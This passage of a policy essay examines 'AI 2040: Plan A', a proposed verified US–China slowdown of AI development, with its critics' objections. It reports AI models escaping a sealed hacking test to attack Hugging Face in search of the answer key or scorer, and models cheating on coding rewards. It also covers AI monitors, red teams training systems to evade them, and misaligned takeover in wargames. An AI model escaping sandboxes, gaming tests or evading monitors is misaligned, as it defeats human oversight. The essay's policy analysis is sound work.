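When training resumes, it is done by the same companies as before, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Over a year or two other countries join, especially those with large AI programmes or a part in making chips, and the group becomes the Consortium. Each government regulates its own companies, monitors what the others allow, and argues with them if it disagrees, since the Consortium has no central regulator.

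In the mid-2030s the systems become what the scenario calls "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning they are as good as a top human expert in basically every profession. Without the deal they would have reached this level in 2030. Governments then stop raising the limit on AI capability. Kokotajlo dates this second pause to the mid-2030s at one point in the interview and to the late 2030s at another. Companies can still run more copies of their existing models, and billions of copies work on how to align AI smarter than themselves. Alexander allows about ten years for this work, which would run past 2040 if it started in the mid-2030s. If nobody finds a solution, the pause can continue.

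Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give them control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still make the day-to-day decisions, but the AI systems control last-resort powers such as nuclear weapons and would refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers come mostly from people, who might break the deal or start a war. Superintelligence follows in the same year, but he says he chose that timing for narrative flow. If the AI systems advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, he would accept the delay.

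### The four principles

Kokotajlo gives the plan's four principles roughly in order of importance, starting with buying time. Companies may keep improving AI, but they may not let AI systems improve AI as fast as possible. He expects developers to have to stop, reassess and sometimes restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, adding much more than a few months. Safer designs may also be less efficient. A model that reasons in readable English is easier to check than one that reasons in its own internal code, but it might need several times as much compute. Companies could accept that penalty if they had years to spare, but not in a close race.

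Alexander also gives several reasons why the delay shouldn't be too long. Arms control agreements don't last forever. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years. A covert project could be catching up. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train a model that needs a city-sized data centre today, and inspectors can't watch every university. Advanced AI might also help protect against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo says the team modelled the best length for the delay and got an answer not far from ten years. He doesn't remember the exact figure and chose ten partly because it is a round number.

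Under total research transparency, data centres that serve customers stay private, while those that train models publish logs of their activity as it happens. Anyone can then see a model's architecture, how its developers trained it and what they did to align it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished system, stay secret because a terrorist could use them to remove the model's safeguards, and a covert project could start from the best AI in the world without training it.

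Publishing the logs is meant to catch violations faster than inspectors could. If auditors come once a month, a company could break the rules for a month before the next visit. It may also persuade a few overworked officials that dangerous research is harmless. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to object. Kokotajlo pushed for this principle harder than some of his co-authors, who thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He also thinks it is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

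The principle of spreading AI broadly needs few measures of its own, because it mostly follows from slower progress and published research. At the normal pace, a company six months behind the leader has six months of progress to make up. If the leader's AI systems are doing research ten times as fast, the same gap amounts to five years of progress, and the leader may be able to dominate everyone else before the follower catches up. Without an intelligence explosion, and with the leader's methods public, several companies in several countries can reach the frontier.

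Finally, progress should be reversible. If the deal collapses after five years, both countries will have far more compute than when they signed it, and they could race to superintelligence faster than they could have without it. Plan A recommends destroying the compute that companies built after the deal.

Reversing the plan would return both countries to roughly their 2029 stock of chips, but they would keep the research done since then. Kokotajlo concedes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and under total research transparency the whole world would already have learned every new one. The plan tries to limit this problem by letting compute grow quickly while holding back algorithms. It can't remove the problem, because the ten-year delay is only worthwhile if researchers learn something during it.

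### Finding the chips

Verification starts with new AI chips because only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under the deal, these companies sell only to licensed customers, and American and Chinese auditors check where each shipment goes.

Existing chips take more work. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through chip designers' and manufacturers' customer records. In Alexander's account, both governments then move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can inspect them. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer chips are moved. Technicians fit existing data centres with devices that prevent large training runs, after which the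 centres stay open for customers, and companies build new, transparent ones for training.

China has obtained many chips in spite of American export controls, and smuggled chips go unreported. Even if the Chinese government sincerely wanted a deal, it might be unable to say where all the chips in China are, which would look to Washington exactly like cheating. Kokotajlo says that, for the purposes of a deal, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. He would either enforce the export controls or repeal them, since badly enforced controls mainly result in chips that nobody can account for.

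Chips could also report their own location. A chip exchanges messages with several servers in known places, and the servers time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond is at most about 100 km away from it. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another machine and make a chip in a bunker appear to be in a licensed data centre.

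### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors also have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). One method relies on network traffic. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange the results of their calculations, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question on its own. A device that limits traffic between groups can therefore make a large training run impractically slow while leaving the customer service running.

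The line between training a model and serving customers isn't perfectly clear. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes. While the model works on those tasks, the chips behave much as they do when serving customers. A limit on traffic would hinder this kind of training less than the older kind, so inspectors would also need other evidence.

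The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, gives the technology some support from outside the project. It lists several things that inspectors can check now or soon, including how much compute there is, roughly or exactly where it is, and how its owner divides it between training and inference. But being able to check these things in principle doesn't mean that tens of thousands of tamper-proof devices are ready to install, and Friedman's complaint about immature prototypes applies to those devices.

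Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing this equipment, thinks it would take one to two years. Kokotajlo says it would take six to 18 months with a crash programme. He says the plan doesn't have to wait for it, because inspectors could go into the other country's data centres tomorrow and confirm by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. This would be very reliable but very expensive, because every customer would lose the service until the devices were ready.

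The equipment would cost much less than leaving the chips switched off. Kokotajlo says the team estimates single-digit billions of dollars to develop and make the first devices. After that, they would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion one. He gives no breakdown and says the team is uncertain about these figures, but even if they are ten times too low, the equipment would still cost far less than idle chips. A bigger risk is that the devices arrive late or that someone finds a way to fool them.

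### What a covert project could do

The plan has to work even if one side cheats as well as it can, so "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates how much compute inspectors would miss and what a government could do with that compute.

Alexander says investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because big data centres are hard to hide and chip companies keep records. Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres belonging to big companies, with the rest in small data centres, on laptops and elsewhere.

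The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates more precisely that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out the plan's policies, and that both do so competently.

Alexander applies the 98.5% figure both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone, and the difference matters. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, a share chosen only for the arithmetic, hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding 14% of its own. American inspectors would then have found 86% of China's chips, not 98.5%. The share of the world's compute is the right measure for judging whether a covert project could outpace everyone else, but an American president deciding whether China was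 keeping its word would care about the share of China's own chips.

A covert project would also be larger than the percentages make it sound. The team's median estimate is the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips.

Alexander reports that the team concluded a project on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. To study such a project, the team wrote a side story in which the Chinese Communist Party builds one under a hydroelectric power station. They worked out how much electricity it would need, how it could obtain smuggled chips, and how fast its AI would improve with that much compute.

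Neither Alexander nor Kokotajlo gives the intermediate numbers, so the following example uses simplified ones. Suppose the open projects use half of the world's compute and could get from their present level to superintelligence in three months if they raced. A covert project has 1% of the world's compute, one-fiftieth as much. If research speed is proportional to compute, the covert project takes 50 times as long, or 12.5 years. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, it takes about seven times as long, or 21 months. Inspectors have missed the same number of chips in both cases, so the estimate of a decade depends at least as much on how research speed scales with compute as on the quality of the inspections.

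Kokotajlo tells people who find the shorter time more believable that it makes a race without a deal even more dangerous than they thought. If a project with very little compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months. This is a good argument against racing, but a government that needs 21 months for a covert project would still beat rivals who had agreed to wait ten years.

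Kokotajlo says that under Plan A governments can adjust the pace of the open projects to stay ahead of any covert one. They can't speed up too much, because a covert project is probably copying their methods and would speed up too. Chips are harder to copy than published ideas, which is another reason for the plan to let compute grow and hold back algorithms. The estimate of a decade is most vulnerable to a new method that needs far less compute than today's, since a covert project would then already have enough chips.

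### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A calls its emergency brake mutually assured compute destruction. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked. Under Plan A, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Plan A proposes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both.

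One technical measure in AI 2040: Plan A is for companies to build each new chip so that it works only while it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. American chips need a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. Either government can disable the other's new chips without a military attack by no longer sending its code. But politicians may reasonably suspect that an engineer has found a way around the code.

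The other method is crude but harder to cheat. Each country builds its new data centres next door to its rival, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapses, each can send troops to seize the other's data centres, and Plan A predicts that the staff inside would destroy the chips before they could be captured. Kokotajlo contrasts this with a Chinese missile attack on data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which he says could easily start a world war.

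The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, get money, jobs and a stake in the new industry. They also get some control, because each could close the data centres on its own territory. Kokotajlo would accept other hosts that were more willing. He expects a good deal of squabbling over which governments get the power to destroy compute.

If the world's compute doubles every year after 2029, it will be 32 times as large by 2034, and only about 3% of it will date from before the deal. Destroying the rest would put both countries back roughly where they started, but it would also wreck any industry that had come to rely on AI. AI 2040: Plan A deliberately makes the damage this severe. Its view is that a government shouldn't be able to switch off another country's data centres over a tariff, but should be willing to do so if the alternative is a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence.

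### Limits on growth

The ceiling on capability limits how capable an AI system may be, but not how many copies a company runs or how many robots it builds. In the scenario, AI systems and robots do so much of the work that governments begin to worry about economic growth itself, so they limit it to about one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme. They issue a limited number of permits for compute and robots, which companies buy and sell. The revenue pays for a citizen's dividend. Kokotajlo doesn't count the growth cap among the plan's core principles.

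Alexander writes that unequal growth could bring back the arms race. If the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio between them grows by a quarter each year (2.5/2 = 1.25) and is about nine times its starting value after ten years. The richer country could then crush its rival without breaking any rule about AI research. In his account, governments also confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor, partly to prevent anyone from using a medicine factory to make biological weapons.

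### Plans B, C, D and S

When the president has to choose, the scenario presents a flowchart of alternatives, each with its own short story. The table compares them with Plan A, using Kokotajlo's descriptions in 80,000 Hours.

| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China | Why the authors rank it below Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Slows AI research, publishes it and pauses near top human level | A deal that each side can verify | – |
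| B: obstruct China | Spends its lead on safety and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | Conflict after failed talks | It gains some time at the price of escalation |
| C: burn the lead | Adds guardrails, but only as many as it can afford while staying ahead | A race | The lead is only a few months, and alignment probably needs much longer |
| D: do nothing | Lets companies race and puts AI in charge of research, weapons and factories | A race | It leaves the least time to notice mistakes, and one to three companies could end up with enormous power |
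| S: shut it all down | Stops the creation of new AI models but keeps existing ones running | A deal to stop | The deal would probably collapse in time, a covert project could catch up, and the world would lose many of AI's benefits |

The stories for Plans B, C and D all turn on the same event: the United States negotiates but refuses to let China verify American compliance, China finds this unacceptable, and the talks fail. AI 2040: Plan A is right that a deal is unlikely if only one side has to prove anything. But its main story assumes that the United States makes good choices, while in these three the United States refuses the concession that Plan A depends on. Part of Plan A's advantage therefore comes from having a wiser American government. A fairer test would give Plan C the same government and examine what that government could do with a few months' lead if China had refused a reasonable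 offer.

Plan S, a shutdown of AI development, is a closer rival, and *AI 2040: Plan A* treats it as a serious proposal. It would not freeze the economy. Kokotajlo thinks that if AI progress had stopped in 2026, people would still have spent the next 20 years finding uses for the existing models, with effects as large as the internet's. He also accepts that a shutdown might be better than Plan A at keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. His main objection is that it wouldn't last, and that companies would go back to racing when it ended. A covert project could also overtake the open projects more easily under Plan S, because they would have stopped advancing.

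He would probably change his mind if he were convinced that countries could keep a deal stable for decades. The choice also depends on whether researchers need more capable AI systems to solve alignment. If they do, stopping now would deny them the best tool they could have. If today's systems are enough, or if alignment depends on work that needs little compute, building AI up to top human level adds danger for little benefit. AI 2040: Plan A describes the best version of Plan S as a halt of several years followed by a careful restart, which differs from Plan A mostly in how capable AI should be when everyone stops.

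Other groups have proposals that resemble parts of this list. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025, is a theory of deterrence by sabotage. Its proponents argue that any state that understands how superintelligence would affect its security will sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much to gain by rushing ahead. The threat resembles the sabotage in Plan B, but under MAIM its purpose is to prevent a race to dominance, and the United States is as much a target as China. Unlike mutually assured compute destruction, MAIM doesn't depend on a treaty. Each state threatens whatever its rival has built, including data centres on the rival's home soil, whereas under Plan A the two governments agree beforehand which data centres each may destroy and put them where an attack would kill fewer people.

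Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement close to Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and keeps today's safe AI applications available. Its members would track chips and check how they are used, as under Plan A. The halt would have no target end year and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk. The agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, including some of the algorithm research that companies would have to publish under Plan A.

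## How the plan answers the risks, and what happens if it breaks down

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe is something like 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He and his co-authors still recommend the plan because they think the other options are worse, with only a shutdown coming close. That judgement depends on how well the plan handles five problems they expect superintelligence to bring, and on what state the world is in if the deal collapses partway through.

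### Five problems, in order of concern

Loss of control worries the authors most. Kokotajlo says nobody really controls AI systems even now, and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it believed was sealed, but they broke out and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. According to early accounts, including the one in the interview, the models were looking for the answer key. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Either way, the goal was small and short-term. Kokotajlo expects later systems to run companies or military campaigns, with goals spanning years, and he thinks that in a race they would more likely than not turn against people.

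Plan A addresses the risks by slowing AI development, publishing training logs and pausing for a long time when AI is near top human level. The main risk left is human error. The authors think the most likely way for the plan to fail, once a deal exists, is that regulators examine a dangerous system, decide it's safe and approve it. Kokotajlo worries most about this happening in the early years, when regulators have had the least practice.

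The next risk is concentrated power. The authors expect AI systems eventually to do most of the work and most of the fighting, so whoever commands them would hold most of the power. By default, that could be the heads of one to three companies. This could start without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo points to evidence that Anthropic's model, Claude, is a little more likely to recommend a job when the employer is Anthropic than when it is OpenAI. A political bias of that size, repeated over millions of conversations before an election, could change the result without anyone being able to prove it.

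Plan A spreads the most advanced AI across several companies and countries, and publishing the training methods lets outsiders look for biases and hidden loyalties. The plan would also restrict AI built to persuade people. An oligarchy is still possible, and Kokotajlo concedes that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could make a deal among themselves. In one of the group's role-playing exercises, researchers solved alignment, but the American president made himself dictator and split the world with Xi Jinping.

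The third problem is war between great powers. If a country were a few months from superintelligence, its rivals would think it was a few months from being able to defeat them all. Kokotajlo imagines Vladimir Putin watching Russian jobs go to American companies while he expects an AI to invent a counter to his nuclear weapons. A leader in that position might fight while he still could. Plan A removes much of the motive by letting other countries catch up, and breaking the deal would do more economic harm each year as economies come to depend on the new data centres. Plan A can't do much about older disputes. A war over Taiwan could end the inspections even if AI had nothing to do with starting it.

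The fourth risk is unemployment. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the citizen's dividend replaces lost wages. Unemployment would also give governments less reason to look after their citizens, whom they now need as workers and soldiers. The authors hope that honest AI advisers would help voters notice when they were losing influence, but people would still depend on the dividend and on whoever sets it. The authors predict that foreigners would get less than Americans, though they would not choose this themselves.

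Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small states comes last among the risks, because defenders will usually have more money and better AI. Biological weapons may be an exception, since one attacker with a good enough pathogen could do harm that no amount of spending on defence could undo. Plan A bans new advanced open-weight models and invests in defences. Kokotajlo calls this answer perhaps even less satisfying than the plan's answers to the other risks. One of the plan's authors accepted that dropping the ban would probably lead to engineered pandemics eventually, but thought the defences might hold off the worst of them for long enough. This was in a reply to readers of a critique by 1a3orn, a pseudonymous critic of the AI Futures Project.

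### Using human-level AI to prepare for something smarter

The plan's argument about loss of control depends on the 2030s, when governments keep AI at about the level of top human experts. Kokotajlo describes three stages of work.

In the first part of the plan, everyone assumes that the AI systems can't be trusted. Whenever one does a task, several others, trained by different companies, monitor it. Separate teams train AI systems to misbehave without the monitors noticing. When one succeeds, engineers fix the weakness it exploited and the teams try again. This can work at human level because a human expert can still review a piece of work and say what the system should have done. Nobody could do that for a much smarter system, which is why the ceiling on capability matters so much.

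With those safeguards in place, researchers try to make the systems actually trustworthy. They expect to find bad habits, many of them learnt in training. For example, developers train models on some coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can earn the reward only by cheating. Companies already look for and remove such problems, but this isn't their top priority in a race. With more time they could clean the data properly, redesign models to do more of their reasoning in writing, and study what goes on inside them. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment would produce systems with a strong aversion to lying, but nobody could prove that the aversion would survive every new situation.

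Those systems then take on the harder research. A billion of them, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion years of thinking in a year. They might find designs that people can understand from the ground up, or a proof that a system will keep behaving well. Each trusted generation could help design the next. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would manage this in a decade, but he finds it plausible in a few years with the AI workforce.

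The plan has enough labour, but a billion researchers are useful only if someone can tell their good answers from their bad ones.

### Soares's objection and the case for a shutdown

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people and AI systems working on alignment together would converge on wrong answers. He would rather governments shut down frontier development.

It could happen without any plotting by the AI. Researchers approve the proposals that convince them, training makes the systems better at producing convincing proposals, and after a few years everyone agrees. In most engineering, a failure such as a bridge collapse eventually exposes this kind of mistake. But nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without building one, and a method that works on systems weaker than their overseers may fail on a stronger one. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder,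 argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that there would be no second attempt. If they're right, extra AI labour could make people more confident in a mistake without making the mistake less likely.

Kokotajlo understands MIRI's researchers to expect the failure even earlier. They think the people in charge will approve a design that only seems aligned before anyone has a workforce of honest human-level systems. His own main worry about regulators is very similar, though he thinks this failure is less likely if governments carry out Plan A really well, which he doesn't expect. His overall view was that people won't solve these problems in time.

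His main argument against a shutdown is still that it wouldn't last, and the group's exercises have produced a similar failure. The players agreed to slow down but relied on cutting the compute used for AI development, without being able to see what companies did with the rest. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't help with alignment research, so after a couple of years the players were not much better off. Then a new administration ended the slowdown and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening roughly twice in about ten games that began with an agreement on Plan A. With so few games, all run by the plan's own authors, the results illustrate the worry but are weak evidence of how likely it is.

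Instability also counts against Plan A. A deal signed in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and its authors give it only about an even chance of still working well after ten years. So its defenders have to argue that an interrupted Plan A leaves more behind than an interrupted shutdown: better alignment research, experienced regulators and a public that understands AI. Soares's objection concerns the research. A few years of sound research are worth having even if the deal then fails. But if people and AI have spent those years convincing each other of something false, a shutdown that collapses on the same day is better, because it leaves the world with less capable AI and less false confidence.

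An interrupted Plan A would also leave behind many chips. So would a shutdown of the kind Kokotajlo describes, because companies could keep building data centres to serve existing models. A stricter shutdown could also stop chip production, but a hidden stock of chips would then be worth much more to whoever had it.

### Dry tinder

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a think tank that studies the transition to advanced AI, worries about an overhang. An overhang is compute or research ideas that accumulate during a slowdown and would speed progress if it ended. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The plan holds back software on the brink of an intelligence explosion while the hardware for one keeps growing.

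In the authors' supplement, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold rise by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in total. He uses the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compute rises tenfold twice by 2033, making the explosion 5², or 25, times as fast. By 2040 it has risen tenfold four times, making the explosion 5⁴, or 625, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

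The 14-hour figure for 2040 is a rough estimate. It becomes about a day and a half with the slowest growth in the supplement's range for the later years, and about five hours with the fastest. If ten times the compute only doubled the speed, the 2040 explosion would take 23 days. Some work also takes a fixed time however many chips a company has, because researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If such waiting took up a tenth of the original year, or 36.5 days, and compute sped up only the rest, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. That is still only a seventh to a tenth of the year the world would have had without the deal.

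With more compute, an explosion could also start in more places. By the late 2030s, many companies and several countries would have enough chips and published research to attempt one. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, every government would have to wonder whether another was about to do so, and would be tempted to go first.

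How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous the situation already was. Davidson says that someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. The potential loss is much greater for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects that, without the deal, a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven explosion altogether.

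Whether Plan A is better than no deal depends partly on how high the risk would be without one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the deal has an even chance of collapsing, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it holds. For someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10%, Plan A is worse than no deal if a collapse raises the risk above 18%, because the average of 18% and 2% is 10%. For someone who starts at 50%, a collapse would have to raise the risk above 98%. So people who are only moderately worried about AI, whose support a treaty would also need, should be the most concerned about the danger from a collapse.

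### How much compute would have to go

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson's numbers can also show how thorough it would have to be:

| Share of the world's compute destroyed | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length of the explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 90% | 73 days | 3 days |
| 99% | 1 year | 15 days |
| 99.9% | – | 73 days |
| 99.99% | – | 1 year |

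The dashes mark cases in which less compute would survive than existed before the deal, which isn't part of the plan. The aim is to destroy everything built since the deal, and if that worked, the explosion would again take a year. Destroying 90% of the world's data centres would be an extraordinary military and technical success, but in 2040 it would gain less than two and a half days. Even destroying 99% would only return the world to its position in 2033 with nothing destroyed. The destruction would therefore have to be more thorough each year, while the industry being destroyed became more valuable.

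The rival would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as chips. If the chip factories survived, the country that broke the deal could soon replace its data centres, and if the robots survived, they could soon rebuild the factories. This is part of the reason for confining the factories and robots to special economic zones within the rival's reach. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would in practice mean destroying the vast majority of the physical economy.

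The published research would survive too, including algorithms that the Consortium had banned companies from using because they were too dangerous. A government that broke the deal could start using them all almost at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that they were worth a tenfold increase in compute. The explosion would then take 73 days even if every chip made since the deal were gone. In 2040, with 90% of compute destroyed, the three days would shrink back to 14 hours.

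Kokotajlo expects that a breakdown would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because scientists would understand AI better and more people would be prepared. That could well be true if the destruction were nearly complete and alignment research had advanced faster than forbidden ideas accumulated, but it would be hard to defend if either condition failed badly.

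### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Deterrence also requires the other side to detect cheating and respond quickly. In Forethought's essay, Davidson describes how a careful cheat might first compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws, and then start a secret intelligence explosion. During the explosion, it would copy the model weights and new ideas to somewhere safe, disable the kill switches in its chips and ready troops to defend its data centres. If the other side took three days to notice and respond, a 15-day explosion would be a fifth over, but a 14-hour one would have ended long before.

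Kokotajlo thinks that with the logs published live, someone would notice a dangerous project almost as quickly as possible. This assumes the logs are genuine, and a government planning to break the deal would probably try to fake them first.

A third power would complicate the plan. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of American forces and others within reach of Chinese forces. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could instead run an intelligence explosion together, and the United States couldn't stop it.

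Davidson is most concerned that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same reasoning, if the United States broke the deal, China wouldn't destroy American compute because the United States would destroy China's in return. Retaliation would do certain and immediate harm to China's own citizens and companies, to prevent a danger that some of its leaders might doubt.

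It might not even help China win the race that followed. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep some chips in cold storage, where their rivals can't destroy them, in amounts that match what they had before the deal. The United States has 80% of this stored compute and China has 8%. If each side destroyed everything it could reach, America's lead over China would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. These figures make the threat more believable from Washington than from Beijing, which is awkward for a system meant to restrain both.

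Companies would fight it too. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

1a3orn adds that nuclear deterrence had a clear signal. Radar stations in places such as Siberia, Greenland and Canada could detect a launch, and each side knew the other could do so. With AI, leaders would instead rely on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, to judge that an intelligence explosion had begun or might have begun. Leaders who understood this would doubt that anyone would destroy compute in response, but they might fear that someone would do it for another reason. An unstable president could give the order, or China could decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did and that it would come out ahead if both sides lost them.

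Warnings of nuclear attack weren't always clear either. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But he was deciding whether a physical event had happened. In a dispute about AI, both governments might look at the same published training run and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

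The two governments could make the trigger for the threat clearer, and so more like a radar signal, by tying it to acts they can observe. A government that expelled inspectors, cut off access to its logs or moved troops towards a data centre would have crossed an agreed line, whatever experts thought of its research. This wouldn't cover the failure the authors fear most, in which a country's regulators openly approve something dangerous because they believe it's safe.

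Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He describes a scenario with a new, very pro-AI president and some real progress on alignment, in which American companies announce that they now see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced but are too scared of the consequences to destroy anything. He argues that even then the world would have had several years to study the problem and criticise the companies' case, and that the rest of the world would act if it really thought it faced conquest or extinction.

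That last step is doubtful. A government may hold back because it thinks the danger is small or because acting would collapse its own economy, and outsiders can't tell which. The plan is designed to make acting cause huge economic damage, but the greater the damage, the more danger a government would tolerate before acting.

### Changing the plan

Davidson suggests several fixes. Developers worldwide could train their AI systems to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, though the people who maintain the equipment would need help finding those weaknesses. The United States could keep its military out of the country that hosts its data centres, and other governments could accept the same rule. As the overhang grew, governments could also let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without human approval.

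An automatic response would make the threat much more believable, since worry about the stock market wouldn't stop a machine from carrying it out. But there would also be no one like Petrov to recognize a false alarm and hold back. Engineers would need a definition of a violation precise enough to program, which 1a3orn says is missing. And governments would be trusting AI with the power to destroy much of the economy during a pause that exists because they don't yet know how far to trust it.

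His larger proposal is to reverse which kind of growth Plan A allows. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal broke down, everyone could start building again, but this would take years, so no one would have thousands of times more compute ready to switch on.

Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative and said he would be very happy with it. He still prefers his own version, partly because governments can destroy chips but not algorithms. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of the existing kind, because they can break the methods that kept the old kind safe. And a world with plenty of chips could run a safer design even if it needed ten times as much computation.

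Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer for alignment, and that better software is more likely to leak to covert projects. Companies could limit the leaks by strengthening security and by favouring algorithms that only work at very large scale or only run well on their own specialised chips. He leans towards starting with software, which keeps more options open because a government can build data centres later but will find it very hard to give them up once it has them. He is right about the chips, but a government can't give up a dangerous method either once researchers have published it.

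One reader who replied on Forethought's site thought software-first would be meaningfully worse, because someone might discover a new approach that learns continually from very little data, and inspectors could not count ideas the way they count chips. The reader also thought that good enough verification would solve most of the problems with compute destruction, and asked whether it would make sense to slow chip production as well.

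Slower production would ease several of these problems. If the world's compute rose tenfold by 2040 (about 26% a year) instead of 10,000-fold, a one-year explosion would still take 73 days after a collapse, even if nobody destroyed any data centres. Tenfold growth would also provide enough compute for Kokotajlo's example of a safer design that needs ten times as much. But the world would give up much of the scenario's economic boom, and with it a good part of the dividend meant to replace people's wages.

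## Whether governments would agree, and how they would settle disputes

All of these designs assume that the United States and China have already signed a deal. The first two criticisms in thezvi's list of the top ten criticisms of *AI 2040* are that the United States would never do it and that China would never do it.

The scenario assumes that the United States will act wisely, but it is supposed to forecast how other governments would react. A reader at Astral Codex Ten found the assumption about America "so fantastic" that smaller problems with the plan hardly mattered. The reader also said that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could put this deal together.

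Even with that assumption, the authors have to show that it would be wise to want the deal, that a president could carry it out, and that the Chinese government would agree.

### What each side would get

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an American national security official could want the deal for three reasons: loss of control, the risk of war, and a power struggle at home. He thinks one may be enough to persuade someone who rejects the other two. In the power struggle, a president and a company's chief executive might fight over who commands the superintelligence. The winner could end American democracy, and protecting that democracy is much of the reason for wanting to beat China. He accepts that the hardest people to persuade are those who expect to command the superintelligence themselves.

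China would want a deal because it is behind. In the scenario's 2029, American companies have better models and far more compute, which keeps widening the gap. A deal would give China American training methods and several years to catch up, instead of letting power concentrate in the United States.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects that they will probably refuse a deal as long as they hold both views. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might make them take loss of control more seriously. They might stop believing that time is on their side if they concluded that they had too few chips to catch up before superintelligence arrived.

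Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to a consortium that exposes Chinese research, limits the army and reduces the Party's power. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives this some support. It describes AGI as less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, and AI in China as a means rather than an end. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories may not feel that it is losing a race to superintelligence.

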